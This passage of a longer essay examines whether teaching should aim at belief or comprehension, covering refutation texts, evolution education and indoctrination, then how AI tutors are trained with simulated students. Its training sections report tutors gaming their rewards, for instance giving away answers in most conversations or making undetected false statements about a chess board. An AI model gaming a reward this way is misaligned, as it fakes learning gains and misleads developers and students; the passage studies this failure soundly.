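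Other studies have found gains in understanding. In *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts* (2011), undergraduates read either a refutation text or an expository text about energy, wrote down what they remembered and took a test later. Those who read the refutation text didn't remember more of what they had read than the other group did. But they made more inferences, by connecting distant parts of the text and by adding things they already knew, and they learned more. One would expect this if a refutation helps readers see how an account fits together. The gain in learning may have been small, since Schroeder and Kucera put it at 0.18, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

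*Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts* (2025) reports that people who had read refutation texts gave better written explanations than people who had read other texts, but did no better on true-or-false questions. If refutation only changed which statements people judge to be true, one would predict nearly the reverse. Beker also tested understanding, for example by asking students to imagine a planet with extreme seasons and explain what could cause them. In her first experiment, students scored 13.95 out of 18 on topics with a refutation and 7.44 on the others. Part of that gap came from the topics. When Beker swapped which topics had a refutation in a second experiment with different students, the scores were 13.00 and 11.98. Comparing the same topics across the two experiments, scores were higher with refutation and explanation by about 2 points for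 the set that included the seasons and about 5.6 for the other set. Readers of the control stories had seen the correct fact, but could do less with it without the explanation. We can't tell how much the refutation itself added.

Sinatra and Broughton, in *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, suggest that refutation texts might help understanding partly because they tend to explain causes more than ordinary expository texts do. If so, some experiments may have compared a good explanation with a poor one.

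Most of this research wasn't designed to separate belief from understanding. Schroeder and Kucera counted tests of factual learning and excluded beliefs and opinions. Danielson and colleagues drew on the same body of research but counted accurate beliefs. A question such as "What causes the seasons?" can count as a test of either factual learning or belief, unless the researcher adds "if the text is right".

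### Language models as refuters

A chat assistant can ask learners what they believe, which the writer of a printed text has to guess. It could find out whether the learner in Canada thinks that distance causes the seasons or that the tilt brings Canada nearer the Sun, and then address that idea. The meta-analytic figures don't measure how well this would work, because Danielson and colleagues excluded studies in which people discussed the topic with a teacher, another student or an automated tutor. The experiments on conspiracy theories used replies tailored this way but measured only agreement.

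In *Implementing Large Language Models to Support Misconception-Based Collaborative Learning*, Cheah, Shorey and colleagues (2026) propose using language models to produce misconceptions for students to correct. For example, they asked GPT-4o what pharmacy students might get wrong about the hepatic extraction ratio, the fraction of a drug that the liver removes from the blood in a single pass. The model's answer was that students might confuse the ratio with hepatic clearance, which also depends on how fast blood flows through the liver. Students would look for the error on their own, then discuss it in small groups and present their reasoning to the class. In another version, the model plays a junior trainee and the students explain the error to it.

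The paper describes this method but doesn't test it on students, and Cheah and colleagues call for longer studies of what students learn from it. They also warn that the model's misconceptions may differ from those of a particular class. The version with the trainee is attractive for a comprehension objective because students do the explaining and a teacher can see what they understand. But explaining a claim tends to make people believe it more, so this exercise would probably change beliefs too.

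A trial could test a refuting tutor by giving half the students a model that asks what they think and then argues against any misconception, and the other half a model that only explains the correct account. If the first group ended up with more accurate beliefs but did no better on questions about what the account implies, the refutation would have worked mainly as persuasion.

### Whether a comprehension objective requires refutation

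A system with an accuracy objective must sometimes argue against what the learner thinks. In Mason and Geller's study, participants still endorsed the misconception in 40 percent of answers right after an expository text, compared with 21 percent after a refutation. A tutor that avoided contradicting people would leave many of them with false beliefs it could have corrected. But a system built to persuade could use the same format for a false claim: "Many people think that the tilt causes the seasons. This is wrong." Refutation is therefore not a safe sign of honest teaching, and experiments on correcting misconceptions can't show whether it works better for true claims than for false ones.

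The case for refutation is weaker if the system is optimized only for understanding. It must still address misconceptions that distort what the learner reads. Someone who takes "leans toward the Sun" to mean "gets nearer" has misunderstood the tilt account and would give wrong answers about what it implies. To prevent this, the system must explain how the tilt account differs from the distance theory. It could write, "On this account, the northern half is warm in June because of the angle of the light, not because it is nearer the Sun." That sentence contrasts the ideas without saying which is true. In Kendeou's framework, the learner has to hold both ideas in mind and keep them apart, but the new one doesn't have to dominate.

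Some evidence suggests that leaving out the verdict affects belief. Danielson and colleagues included studies that compared refutation texts with texts presenting two sides of an issue without refuting either. Refutation texts still had an advantage of 0.55 in final scores and 0.34 in change. So a system that contrasted two accounts without refuting the wrong one would probably correct fewer false beliefs than one that refuted it. These studies did not measure what people thought each side implied, so a contrast might produce as much comprehension as a refutation.

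Contrasting the accounts would hardly be neutral, though. To explain how they differ, the system would naturally mention that they make different predictions about January, and the learner already knows that January is cold in Canada. That is enough to make a thoughtful person dissatisfied with the distance theory, even if the system doesn't say the theory is wrong.

Other misconceptions don't interfere with understanding the correction, so a system rewarded only for comprehension would have no reason to refute them. For example, someone who thinks the peregrine falcon is still on the endangered list can understand the claim that it was removed in 1999 without believing it.

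## Whether a teacher should aim at belief: the case of evolution

Few teachers would mind if a student doubted the news about the peregrine falcon, but they mind much more when a student understands evolution and doesn't believe it. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values shape their views of science, describes an American high-school student named Krista. She took an advanced biology course, tutored other students in a class that covered the history of life on Earth, and wanted to become a vet. The researcher Ronald Hermann interviewed her because she scored nearly perfectly on a test about evolution. But Krista rejected evolution on religious grounds and said it "would be wrong" to believe that humans and apes share an ancestor.

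A system with a comprehension objective would have nothing left to teach her. Educators disagree about whether her biology teacher does.

### Understanding is enough

Mike Smith, a science educator, and Harvey Siegel, a philosopher of education, argued in 2004 that the teacher has succeeded. In their view the main goal of science education is knowledge and understanding. Belief may be desirable, but it should not be an explicit aim.

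In *Should Teachers Aim to Get Their Students to Believe Things?*, Siegel (2017) takes understanding a theory to mean that a student can define its central concepts, explain how those concepts are related, show how the theory applies to particular cases and use it on unfamiliar problems. The student also appreciates at least some of the evidence that makes the theory worthy of belief.

According to Siegel, belief usually follows understanding. People who learn how chemists explain bonding normally come to believe that atoms combine that way. But many students who can answer exam questions about Newton's first law still expect, when psychologists test them, that an object will go in whatever direction someone pushes it. And nobody wants students in a world religions class to believe everything they learn to understand.

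One might object that schools aim at knowledge, and that nobody can know something without believing it. Siegel replies by separating two statements:

- According to evolutionary theory, new species typically form where populations are geographically isolated.
- New species typically form where populations are geographically isolated.

Krista can know and believe the first statement without believing the second. The same small difference in wording separated questions about what the tilt account implies from questions about what causes the seasons.

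Siegel's reasons for having teachers aim only at understanding are partly political. American public schools may not push students toward or away from a religion, and evolution contradicts what some religions teach. Laats and Siegel (2016), in *Teaching Evolution Isn’t About Changing Beliefs*, say that creationists are wrong about the age of the Earth but right that schools should not subject their children to hostile religious indoctrination. Siegel also argues, on moral grounds, that respecting students as persons means leaving their beliefs up to them.

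He does want Krista to believe one thing, that evolution is the best scientific account of the current evidence. His position therefore combines a comprehension objective for the theory with an accuracy objective only for how well the evidence supports it.

This combination is less neutral than it looks. Krista can say both that evolution is the best account science has and that scripture outranks science. Siegel also mentions students who understand evolution but reject the standards by which its evidence counts as good. But he holds that understanding the theory includes appreciating that the evidence makes it worthy of belief, and it is hard to see how these students could appreciate that.

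### The case for adding belief

In 2016 Smith and Siegel added belief to their goals, writing that biology teachers should try to bring students to believe, on the basis of the evidence, that evolutionary theory is at least approximately true. They reasoned that belief aims at truth. To believe something is to take it to be true, and evidence is how we find out what is true, so a teacher who presents strong evidence has no obvious reason not to care whether students draw the conclusion.

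This is an accuracy objective, since a teacher who followed it would have to teach something else if the evidence turned against evolution.

Smith and Siegel illustrate their goals with a teacher, Ms. James, whose letter to parents about her evolution unit leaves out the goals about belief. They approve of the omission because "believe" has several everyday meanings and parents could easily misunderstand it. That is a fair worry, since many people hear "belief" as "faith". But one test for telling a teacher from a persuader was whether they are willing to disclose their aims, and Krista's parents might feel misled if they later saw the full list.

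In his 2017 talk, Siegel still said that students should not be "expected to believe" evolution. The two positions are compatible if a teacher may hope that students will believe evolution, and may offer evidence for it, but may not require them to believe it. Siegel says teachers should not try to shape beliefs *directly*, which leaves them free to influence beliefs by giving reasons.

### Teaching students to doubt

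Keith Taber, a professor of science education at Cambridge, takes nearly the opposite view in *Knowledge, beliefs and pedagogy* (2016). He argues that good science teaching discourages belief in the ideas it teaches, whether they concern evolution, magnets or chemical bonds.

His main reason is that scientific theories are always open to revision. Newton's mechanics seemed to be the final description of how things move until tests prompted by Einstein's work showed that it was a model with limits, although it was good enough to get people to the Moon. *Beliefs and Science Education* (Taber, 2017) adds examples in which belief got in the way. Chemists used to call helium, neon and similar elements the "inert gases", and the conviction that they could not react probably delayed the discovery that some of them do. Textbooks often say that a plane stays up because air has farther to go over the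 curved top of the wing and must move faster to keep up with the air below, although nothing requires the two streams to keep up with each other, and many planes can fly upside down.

Taber also thinks belief makes later lessons harder. A student who believes that all chemical bonds are either ionic or covalent has to give up that belief when the class gets to metals. If the teacher had presented the two types as useful models, the student could add a third.

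Taber compares the teacher to a tour guide, an idea he takes from Lisa Borgerding's research on evolution lessons in a rural American school. The teacher shows students how scientists think about living things and why, without expecting them to adopt that view. Taber recommends this approach for all students, though many educators would see it as a compromise for religious ones.

Taber's disagreement with Smith and Siegel is partly about words. Taber defines beliefs as things a person takes "to be true and certain". By that definition, a biologist who is 99 percent sure that species evolved doesn't believe it. Taber also accepts that some scientific ideas are so well tested that we can reasonably treat them as almost certain. All three would presumably be happy with a student who was 99 percent sure and could say why. They would disagree about a student who understood evolution perfectly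 but gave it a probability of 10 percent. Taber could count that as good teaching, but it would fall short of Smith and Siegel's 2016 goals.

Taber's argument also works better for theories than for measurements. He lists several scientific ideas that seem strange to students, including that the Earth is not closer to the Sun in summer. For a student in Canada, this is a matter of measured distances, and a teacher who encouraged doubt about it would only make the student's beliefs less accurate. Taber recognizes another risk, that younger students who are told a theory is uncertain may conclude that it is just some scientist's opinion.

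Taber aims mostly for comprehension. He also wants students to have accurate beliefs about science itself, so that they know how far they can rely on each idea.

### Four marks of indoctrination

The usual objection to aiming at belief is that it amounts to indoctrination. Smith and Siegel took up this objection in *Must Evolution Education that Aims at Belief Be Indoctrinating?* (2019). Some writers hold that teaching for belief in evolution inevitably indoctrinates but is "warranted" in some cases. Others agree that it indoctrinates and conclude that teachers should avoid it. Smith and Siegel's 2016 goals are defensible as ordinary education only if both groups are wrong that teaching for belief must indoctrinate.

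Whether a teacher should aim at belief depends on what indoctrination is. In public debate, using the word often fails to resolve the dispute. *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a familiar pattern in which one side calls a book or topic indoctrination, the other side denies it, and officials eventually decide.

Philosophers have tried to define indoctrination by its content, its method, its outcome or the teacher's intention. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) divides theories into the first three kinds. Casement's *Another Look At Indoctrination* (1983) reviews an older debate that also considered intention.

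Imagine two biology teachers. Ms. Reed presents the evidence for evolution and hopes her students will believe it, but she grades only their understanding. Mr. Cole says evolution is true because scientists say so, ridicules questions and takes points off students who admit to doubts.

| Mark | A teacher indoctrinates by | Ms. Reed | Mr. Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Trying to change what students believe | Yes | Yes |
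| Method | Bypassing students' reasoning | No | Yes |
| Content | Teaching an ideology | No | No |
| Outcome | Leaving students with beliefs that no evidence could shift | Unlikely, but possible | Likely for some |

Siegel uses the first mark when he says that an indoctrinator strives to shape students' beliefs directly. Taken broadly, this mark would make Ms. Reed an indoctrinator, along with every mathematics teacher who wants students to believe that there is no largest prime number. A narrower version would count only the intention that students believe something *whatever the evidence*. Under that version, Mr. Cole is still an indoctrinator but Ms. Reed is not. The narrower version also resembles Klenk's definition of manipulation, which is based on indifference to a person's reasons.

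Casement argues that intention can't be a necessary mark of indoctrination. A teacher might sincerely want students to think for themselves but teach so rigidly that they only learn to recite. A teacher's intentions are also hard to find out. *Intention Is Not Enough* (2007) accepts that we can't verify what is happening in another person's mind but holds that thinking about intentions still helps us understand indoctrination.

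The method mark applies to the lesson instead. Ms. Reed might point out that humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes while the other great apes have 24. If they share an ancestor, two of the ancestor's chromosomes could have joined, and human chromosome 2 does look like two ape chromosomes stuck end to end. Students can follow that reasoning and question it. But Taber observes that a high-school class has time for only a small part of the evidence, so Ms. Reed must ask her students to take a good deal on trust. If every appeal to experts bypassed reasoning, all school science would be indoctrination, so the method mark has to allow for trust that students have good reason to give.

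Neither teacher indoctrinates by the content mark, since evolution is a scientific theory. Siegel points out that evolution has no churches, rituals or moral commandments. This verdict seems too generous to Mr. Cole, whose lesson would be just as bad if it were about magnets. The mark is also unlikely to settle an argument with a parent who objects to evolution, because such people often regard it as an ideology.

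Outcome is the easiest of the four to test. Ms. Reed could ask her students what discovery would make them doubt evolution. A good answer would be a rabbit fossil in rock much older than the first mammals. A student who says nothing could change their mind holds a true belief dogmatically. This test also fits Casement's complaint that the whole debate neglected the learner's experience. But a student might be dogmatic because of something that happened at home, and it would be unfair to call Ms. Reed an indoctrinator for that.

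The method mark and the narrower intention mark lead to the most sensible verdicts on these two teachers. If these marks are right, Ms. Reed can aim at belief without indoctrinating anyone, as long as she relies on reasons and would teach something else if the evidence changed. A developer could check an AI tutor similarly, by asking its users what would make them doubt what they had learned.

### Does belief follow understanding?

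If belief normally follows understanding, a teacher who aims only at understanding gives up very little. American research on evolution has produced conflicting evidence on whether it does.

Dan Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, says that believing in evolution is not correlated with understanding it. The project's *What does "disbelief" in evolution mean?* reports that believers are no more likely than disbelievers to be able to give a passable account of natural selection, random mutation and genetic variation. Few people in either group can. Kahan concludes that Americans who say they believe or disbelieve in evolution are mostly expressing who they are, particularly how religious they are.

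He tested this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. When the Cultural Cognition Project used the standard survey statement, that human beings developed from earlier species of animals, 55 percent answered "true". When the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution", 81 percent did. So roughly a quarter of people seem to know what the theory says but be unwilling to assert it themselves.

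The wording mattered most for religious people. Among less religious respondents, those who knew more about science were more likely to answer "true" to either version. Among people of above-average religiosity, those who knew more were more likely to answer "true" only when the statement mentioned the theory. With the standard statement, they were no more likely to do so, or even slightly less likely. The standard statement is therefore a poor test of what religious people know. If a developer used it to reward an AI tutor, the tutor would get no reward for teaching Krista biology, only for getting her to say something that conflicts with her faith.

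The modified statement is a weak test of understanding, as Kahan concedes. Nearly everyone with even a middling knowledge of science gets it right, and the words "theory of evolution" strongly hint at the answer. A correct answer shows that someone knows the theory's conclusion, which takes much less understanding than explaining natural selection.

In *No Missing Link*, Weisberg and colleagues (2018) used a more demanding test and did find a link between knowledge and acceptance. They surveyed 1,100 people who matched the US population on characteristics such as age, education and politics. The test had 17 questions on topics such as inheritance, variation and natural selection, with a maximum score of 26. The researchers asked what scientists think, so that people who rejected evolution could still show what they knew about it. Participants then chose one of four accounts of how animals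 and plants came to exist.

| Account chosen | Average knowledge score (out of 26) |
|---|---|
| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 |
| They developed through natural processes that God guided the entire time | 12.3 |
| They developed through natural processes that God set up and then left alone | 14.3 |
| They developed entirely through natural processes | 15.2 |

The groups' scores differed modestly. The account people chose explained about 11 percent of the variation, and the first two groups did not differ significantly. Most people did badly, with 68 percent scoring below 60 percent. But knowledge still predicted acceptance after Weisberg and colleagues controlled for religiosity, politics, age, gender and education.

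The conflict with Kahan arises partly because the two sides measured different things. His survey statement was about humans, while Weisberg and colleagues asked about animals and plants. They cite an earlier survey in which 52 percent of people rejected the evolution statement about humans but only 25 percent rejected the same statement about elephants. Their participants also chose from four answers instead of "true" and "false", so they could accept evolution without giving up belief in God. Among the most religious participants who knew a lot about evolution, 79 percent chose the account in which God set up natural processes and then left them alone.

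The tests of knowledge differed too. Kahan's survey measured general knowledge of science, and his claim about understanding evolution rests on other research. Weisberg and colleagues list eight earlier studies that found a correlation and seven that found little or none. Most of these involved high-school or college students, often with tests tied to a particular course. None used a broad test of evolution with a sample of the whole population.

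The two sets of results are also closer than they appear, because Weisberg and colleagues found a weaker link among religious people. Their estimates imply that ten extra points on the test would multiply the odds of choosing one of the last two accounts by about 11 for someone one standard deviation less religious than average, but by about 2.3 for someone one standard deviation more religious. That smaller effect might well disappear if the question were about humans.

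None of this shows whether explaining evolution better will change anyone's mind, since people who already accept evolution may be more willing to learn about it. Weisberg and colleagues cite four studies in which teaching increased acceptance, at least among college students, and two with contrary results. Kahan thinks learning the theory doesn't lead people who said they disbelieved it to say they believe it. So Siegel's claim that belief typically follows understanding looks doubtful for evolution in religious communities, although he allows for religious barriers.

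Whether people accept evolution may depend as much on knowing how science works as on knowing about evolution. Droge-Young (2017), in *Exploring Evolution Acceptance for Better Science Education*, reports that the biologist Ryan Dunk and others found that understanding the nature of science best predicted whether college students accepted evolution. Weisberg and colleagues found more acceptance among people who knew that theories can change and are more than guesses. If this relationship is causal, Taber's lessons on the limits of scientific knowledge could leave more students believing in evolution than lessons meant to convince them.

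Disbelief in evolution doesn't seem to prevent students from learning about it. *Teleological reasoning, not acceptance of evolution, impacts students' ability to learn* (2017) examined undergraduates in a semester-long course on evolutionary medicine. How well they learned natural selection depended on their tendency to explain things by purposes, but whether they accepted evolution made no detectable difference. Someone who thinks giraffes grew long necks *in order to* reach high leaves has misunderstood natural selection, which has no goals. A tutor aiming for understanding would have to correct that idea but could leave a student's religious beliefs alone.

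### Teaching as persuasion

Patricia Alexander, Karen Murphy and other educational psychologists have described teaching as a kind of persuasion. They treat changing students' beliefs as part of a lesson's purpose, as Dole and Sinatra did when they based a model of learning on persuasion research.

Alexander, Fives and colleagues (2002), in *Teaching as Persuasion*, tried this approach with sixth and seventh graders (about 11 to 13 years old). The lessons on Galileo concentrated on the public controversies over his discoveries and the personal consequences he suffered. Teachers led the lessons in some classrooms, and students led them in others. The researchers compared the students' knowledge, beliefs and interest with those of students in other science classes.

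The persuasion classes differed significantly from the comparison classes on all three measures. But even with the same subject and approach, teacher-led lessons did more to change what students knew, while student-led lessons did more to change what they believed.

Students who lead a lesson have to explain the ideas, which may make them believe the ideas more, as explaining did with the science headlines. Students might also find their friends more convincing than their teacher. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Since the lessons took place in whole classrooms, some of the difference could also come from the particular teachers and groups.

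Of the positions on teaching and belief, this one comes closest to a belief-change objective, because the curriculum specifies in advance what students should believe. It also aims at knowledge, and for Galileo's discoveries both aims call for teaching the same conclusions. Even so, a school would choose student-led Galileo lessons if it judged them by students' beliefs, and teacher-led ones if it judged them by a knowledge test.

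## How a model can be trained for comprehension, and how the training goes wrong

A developer training an AI tutor faces the same problem as a school choosing between Galileo lessons, because the choice of test determines which tutor counts as better. To train for comprehension, the developer needs a version of the comprehension formula that a computer can calculate thousands of times without human help.

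### One round of training

Suppose the topic is the seasons. A round of reinforcement learning could go like this:

1. The model writes four explanations of how the tilt causes the seasons.
2. A learner reads one of them and answers ten transfer questions, such as why Canada is cold in January although the Earth is then nearest the Sun. The learner does this for each explanation, starting fresh every time.
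3. The share of right answers becomes the reward. Say the four explanations earn 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average, 0.45, and adjusts the model's weights to make explanations like the last one more likely and explanations like the others less likely.

Training reinforces an explanation that did better without identifying why it did better. The explanation may have pointed out that leaning toward the Sun doesn't bring Canada noticeably closer to it, or it may have contained the answers to the questions.

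Even a small training run needs thousands of explanations, and a person cannot forget one explanation before reading the next. Developers therefore use a *simulated student*, a model that stands in for a learner.

### A chess tutor and its simulated student

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a chess tutor in this way. They first built the student by training a small language model on 100,000 records of 100 players on the website Lichess. Most records paired a position with the player's move. A fifth also contained advice about a bad move, followed by the best move according to Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. The model learned from these records to predict players' moves and to find a better move after reading advice.

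The researchers then trained separate copies on the games of 30 other players. These copies predicted the player's actual move 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a program designed to predict human moves and 23 percent for GPT-5.4, which was given a description of the same player. The researchers used the general version, which imitates players as a group, to train the tutor.

In each round, the tutor saw a position and the bad move that a real player had made there, and wrote some advice. The simulated student read the advice and chose a new move. Stockfish had already rated the possible moves, in units worth one pawn, and the core of the reward was

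tanh(improvement in pawns / 5)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so a few very large improvements don't dominate the training. A new move that was three pawns better earned 0.54, one that was ten pawns better earned 0.96, and an illegal move earned −1.

Two automatic checks could reduce this reward. The first estimated how likely the advice was to be *Socratic*, meaning it led the student with questions. The second looked for false statements about the board, such as a mention of a piece that wasn't there. If the first check put the chance that advice was Socratic at 50 percent, it multiplied the reward by 0.37, so the three-pawn improvement earned 0.20 instead of 0.54.

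Yang and colleagues compared three tutors that started from the same model. The first had no reinforcement learning, the second trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student and without the two checks, and the third trained with the full StudentSim reward. Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it, producing 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor | Advice with no misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers Socratic teaching (1–5) |
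|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did best on every measure, but its largest advantages were in factual accuracy and Socratic style, which only its reward had checked for. On the general quality of guidance, which neither check targeted directly, it gained about a third of a point over the tutor with no reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the improvement to their simulated student, which supplied both the moves and the basis for the checks. A tutor trained on the moves alone would have shown how much the student's learning contributed.

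The raters also judged the advice by reading it. No learner played another game afterward, and the researchers leave that test to a later study. A strong player can spot a false statement about the board, but may be a poor judge of what a weaker player would learn from the advice.

### Giving the answer away

The chess reward only requires the student to find a better move in the position that the advice discusses, with no transfer question, so a tutor could succeed by naming the move. The simulated players found Stockfish's best move 99.6 percent of the time when the advice diagnosed the error directly, and 76 percent of the time when it only asked leading questions. Without the style check, direct advice would usually have received a higher reward.

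*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when nothing discourages this. The tutor discussed a math problem with a simulated student, which then tried the same problem with the conversation still in view. The reward was the student's success rate, minus a penalty if judge models found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly. The table shows the results for different penalties.

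| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Penalty of 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| No reward for success | 7.6 | 3.4% |

A developer who looked only at the student's success would pick the tutor trained with no penalty, which gave away the answer nine times out of ten. Much of its student's improvement presumably came from copying. Some tutors trained with low penalties gave the answer away less openly, by reducing the problem to a question like "2+3=?".

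*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) deals with copying differently. Its teacher model receives a problem together with its solution and only has to explain how to get from one to the other. The reward rises with the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The easiest way to raise that probability is to repeat the solution, so the reward includes a penalty for words that the student, given only the problem and the explanation so far, would have found unlikely. Opening with the final answer therefore loses more reward than writing a step that follows naturally from the one before.

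This penalty might work less well for people with misconceptions. The learner in Canada needs to hear that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, which that learner would find unlikely. In Mason and Geller's experiment with refutation texts, students who found a text surprising were more likely to give up the misconception.

Cetin and colleagues checked whether their reward predicted learning. They had the teacher write 16 explanations for every problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a new student model on the explanations at each rank. The ranking and the 16 students' scores on other problems had a correlation above 0.89. Students of the finished teacher averaged 49.5 percent on three difficult tests, compared with 46.6 percent for students trained on edited explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a model roughly a hundred times larger than the teacher. This is good evidence that a comprehension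 reward can be used to find explanations that teach, though the students were models whose weights changed as they learned, and people don't learn that way.

### Teaching to the test

The obvious remedy for copying is to test the student on a different problem. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) does this with 8,671 pairs of math problems. The tutor teaches one problem of each pair, and the student then attempts a variant with new numbers or a new story. The test hides everything the tutor said, so the student can use only what it wrote during the conversation. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. If it solved the variant 25 percent of the time before the conversation and 55 percent afterward, it improved by 30 points out of a possible 75, so the reward is 0.4.

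The new test alone was not enough, because it stopped rewarding the tutor for giving away the solution but didn't penalize it for doing so. Without a separate penalty, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations. Its simulated student improved by 0.23, almost as much as the 0.25 under the full method, because the student did as well when it copied a solution into its notes as when it worked one out. The full method therefore withholds the reward from any conversation in which the tutor gives away the solution or says something false, which cut the share of conversations with a given-away solution to 31 percent. These figures come from one training run per version, with the smallest tutor. The largest tutor gave away the solution in 9 percent of conversations, the same as before training.

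The variants also test something narrower than comprehension, because a student can solve the same kind of problem with new numbers by following memorized steps. In the seasons example, this would be like giving an explanation that mentions South Africa and then a test about Argentina. Someone who thinks that the tilt brings half the planet nearer the Sun would pass. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could write thousands of math variants, but writing a question like the one about January requires knowing how people misunderstand the subject.

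The reward also changed how the tutor taught. After training, direct explanation fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent of the largest tutor's moves, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent. Macina and colleagues had not told the tutor to ask for justifications. Training apparently favored these requests because they got the student to write down reasoning it could use in the test. Many teachers would approve of the change, but the tutor would have received no reward for a student who silently understood a good explanation.

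The tutor completely stopped setting the student independent work. Each training conversation covered one problem and ended with a test, so training never rewarded the tutor for gradually withdrawing its help, although this would benefit a pupil with an exam in three months.

### Students who learn too willingly

Macina and colleagues call their measure a weak way to rank tutors. All the competent tutors they tested improved the simulated student by 0.19 to 0.29, and two tutors that gave away the answer in 83 and 93 percent of conversations still improved it by 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the student's own attempts. The student was a Llama model making its own mistakes, which is better than a model pretending to be confused. But as the researchers acknowledge, it has no human working memory, feelings or childhood misconceptions.

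The simulated chess student learned from real players' moves, but Lichess doesn't record how players react to advice. Yang and colleagues therefore had language models write the advice and used Stockfish's best move as the player's reply. This taught the simulated student that people play the best move after receiving advice. The researchers measured the simulated players' responsiveness by how often they played that move, and reported 91 percent as a success.

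People are harder to persuade. Some of Mason and Geller's students still endorsed a misconception right after reading a text that refuted it. Chess advice differs from science texts, but a tutor trained on a student who is nearly always persuaded gets little practice with one who says "fine, I believe you" without understanding the explanation. It also gets no practice with someone like Krista, who understands the explanation and rejects it.

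### Comprehension or agreement with the answer key?

All of these rewards depend on correct answers. This hardly matters in math, where students who follow a solution normally accept it. In biology, though, using an answer key means training the tutor for accuracy instead of comprehension, and it could raise its score with a student like Krista only by persuading her.

Grading against an answer key also rewards right answers reached for wrong reasons. The chess tutor that trained with GPT-5.4 as its student could describe the board wrongly and still earn the full reward if GPT-5.4 found a good move. The three strongest raters found no misleading error in 57 percent of its advice, compared with 70 percent for the tutor with no reinforcement learning. They gave only 30 sets of ratings, so the difference may be due to chance, but nothing in the reward would have stopped the tutor from making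 more of these errors.

Simulated students pose a further problem because a language model can already answer many questions correctly. It can answer that South Africa has summer in December after reading a terrible explanation or none at all. Macina and colleagues subtract what the student could answer beforehand, so the tutor gets no credit for it. But if the student could already answer everything, no explanation can score better than another.

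Asking what an account implies would help with both problems, especially if some accounts are false. Suppose the tutor has to explain the theory that Canada has summer when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The developer then asks in two different ways which month the Earth is nearest the Sun.

| Learner | Own answer | Answer if the theory is right | Reward from the answer key | Reward for comprehension |
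|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the theory and rejects it | January | July | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the theory and believes it | July | July | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the theory and answers from memory | January | January | 1 | 0 |

Scoring with the answer key rewards the tutor for the learner who ignored it, whereas scoring with the conditional question rewards it for the two learners who followed the theory, whatever they believe. July is easy to infer here, so a real test would need questions that take several steps of reasoning from the text. The developer could still record learners' own answers, without using them in the reward, to see whether explaining a false account makes people believe it.

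None of the systems described here includes such questions, and adding them would mean changing other parts of the reward. Macina and colleagues withhold the reward if the tutor says anything false, so a tutor trained by their method would lose it for explaining the distance theory in the theory's own terms. The check would instead have to test whether the tutor described the theory faithfully.

### Convincing explanations and useful ones

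A developer could also reward explanations that seem good, without testing the learner. *PEARL* (2026) trains a Socratic tutor largely on scores from a judge model, which rates whole conversations on criteria that include guiding the student and not giving away the answer. A judge can recognize good teaching habits, but it can't observe whether a person learned anything.

Clarity ratings from users are a riskier reward, because users can feel they understand more while accuracy falls, as happened when models were told to persuade with facts. That experiment did not involve training on such ratings, so it can't show how far a model would exploit them.

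In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney used a book recommendation system to test a simple way of measuring this kind of gap. People rated a book after seeing only the system's explanation for recommending it, then rated it again after reading a detailed description, which stood in for reading the book. If the explanation was useful, the two ratings should match. Explanations that showed how similar readers had rated the book led people to overrate it, although an earlier study had found this kind of explanation especially convincing. People's first ratings were more accurate when the explanation listed words from the book's description that matched their tastes, or showed which of their own past ratings had led to the recommendation. A bookseller who chose explanations to get high first ratings would therefore have picked the kind that made customers overrate books the most.

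*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes a similar gap with a modern language model. The researchers showed 320 people facts about a person, such as a student's study time and absences, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a class. Other participants judged whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation by GPT-4o, which had been told to be neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

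The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people decided correctly. But people who read neutral explanations followed the AI's prediction significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time, so following it more often should have helped a little, but people who read explanations seem to have become worse at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

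Only the neutral explanations, which the model wrote without being told to persuade, clearly increased reliance. The extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put some people off, and they slowed decisions. About 23 percent of people who read either kind of persuasive explanation outperformed the AI, compared with about 31 percent of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. A developer who rewarded explanations for getting people to agree with the AI would probably have kept the neutral ones, which look least like persuasion, and users would have decided no better than with no explanation.

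### What happened to real students

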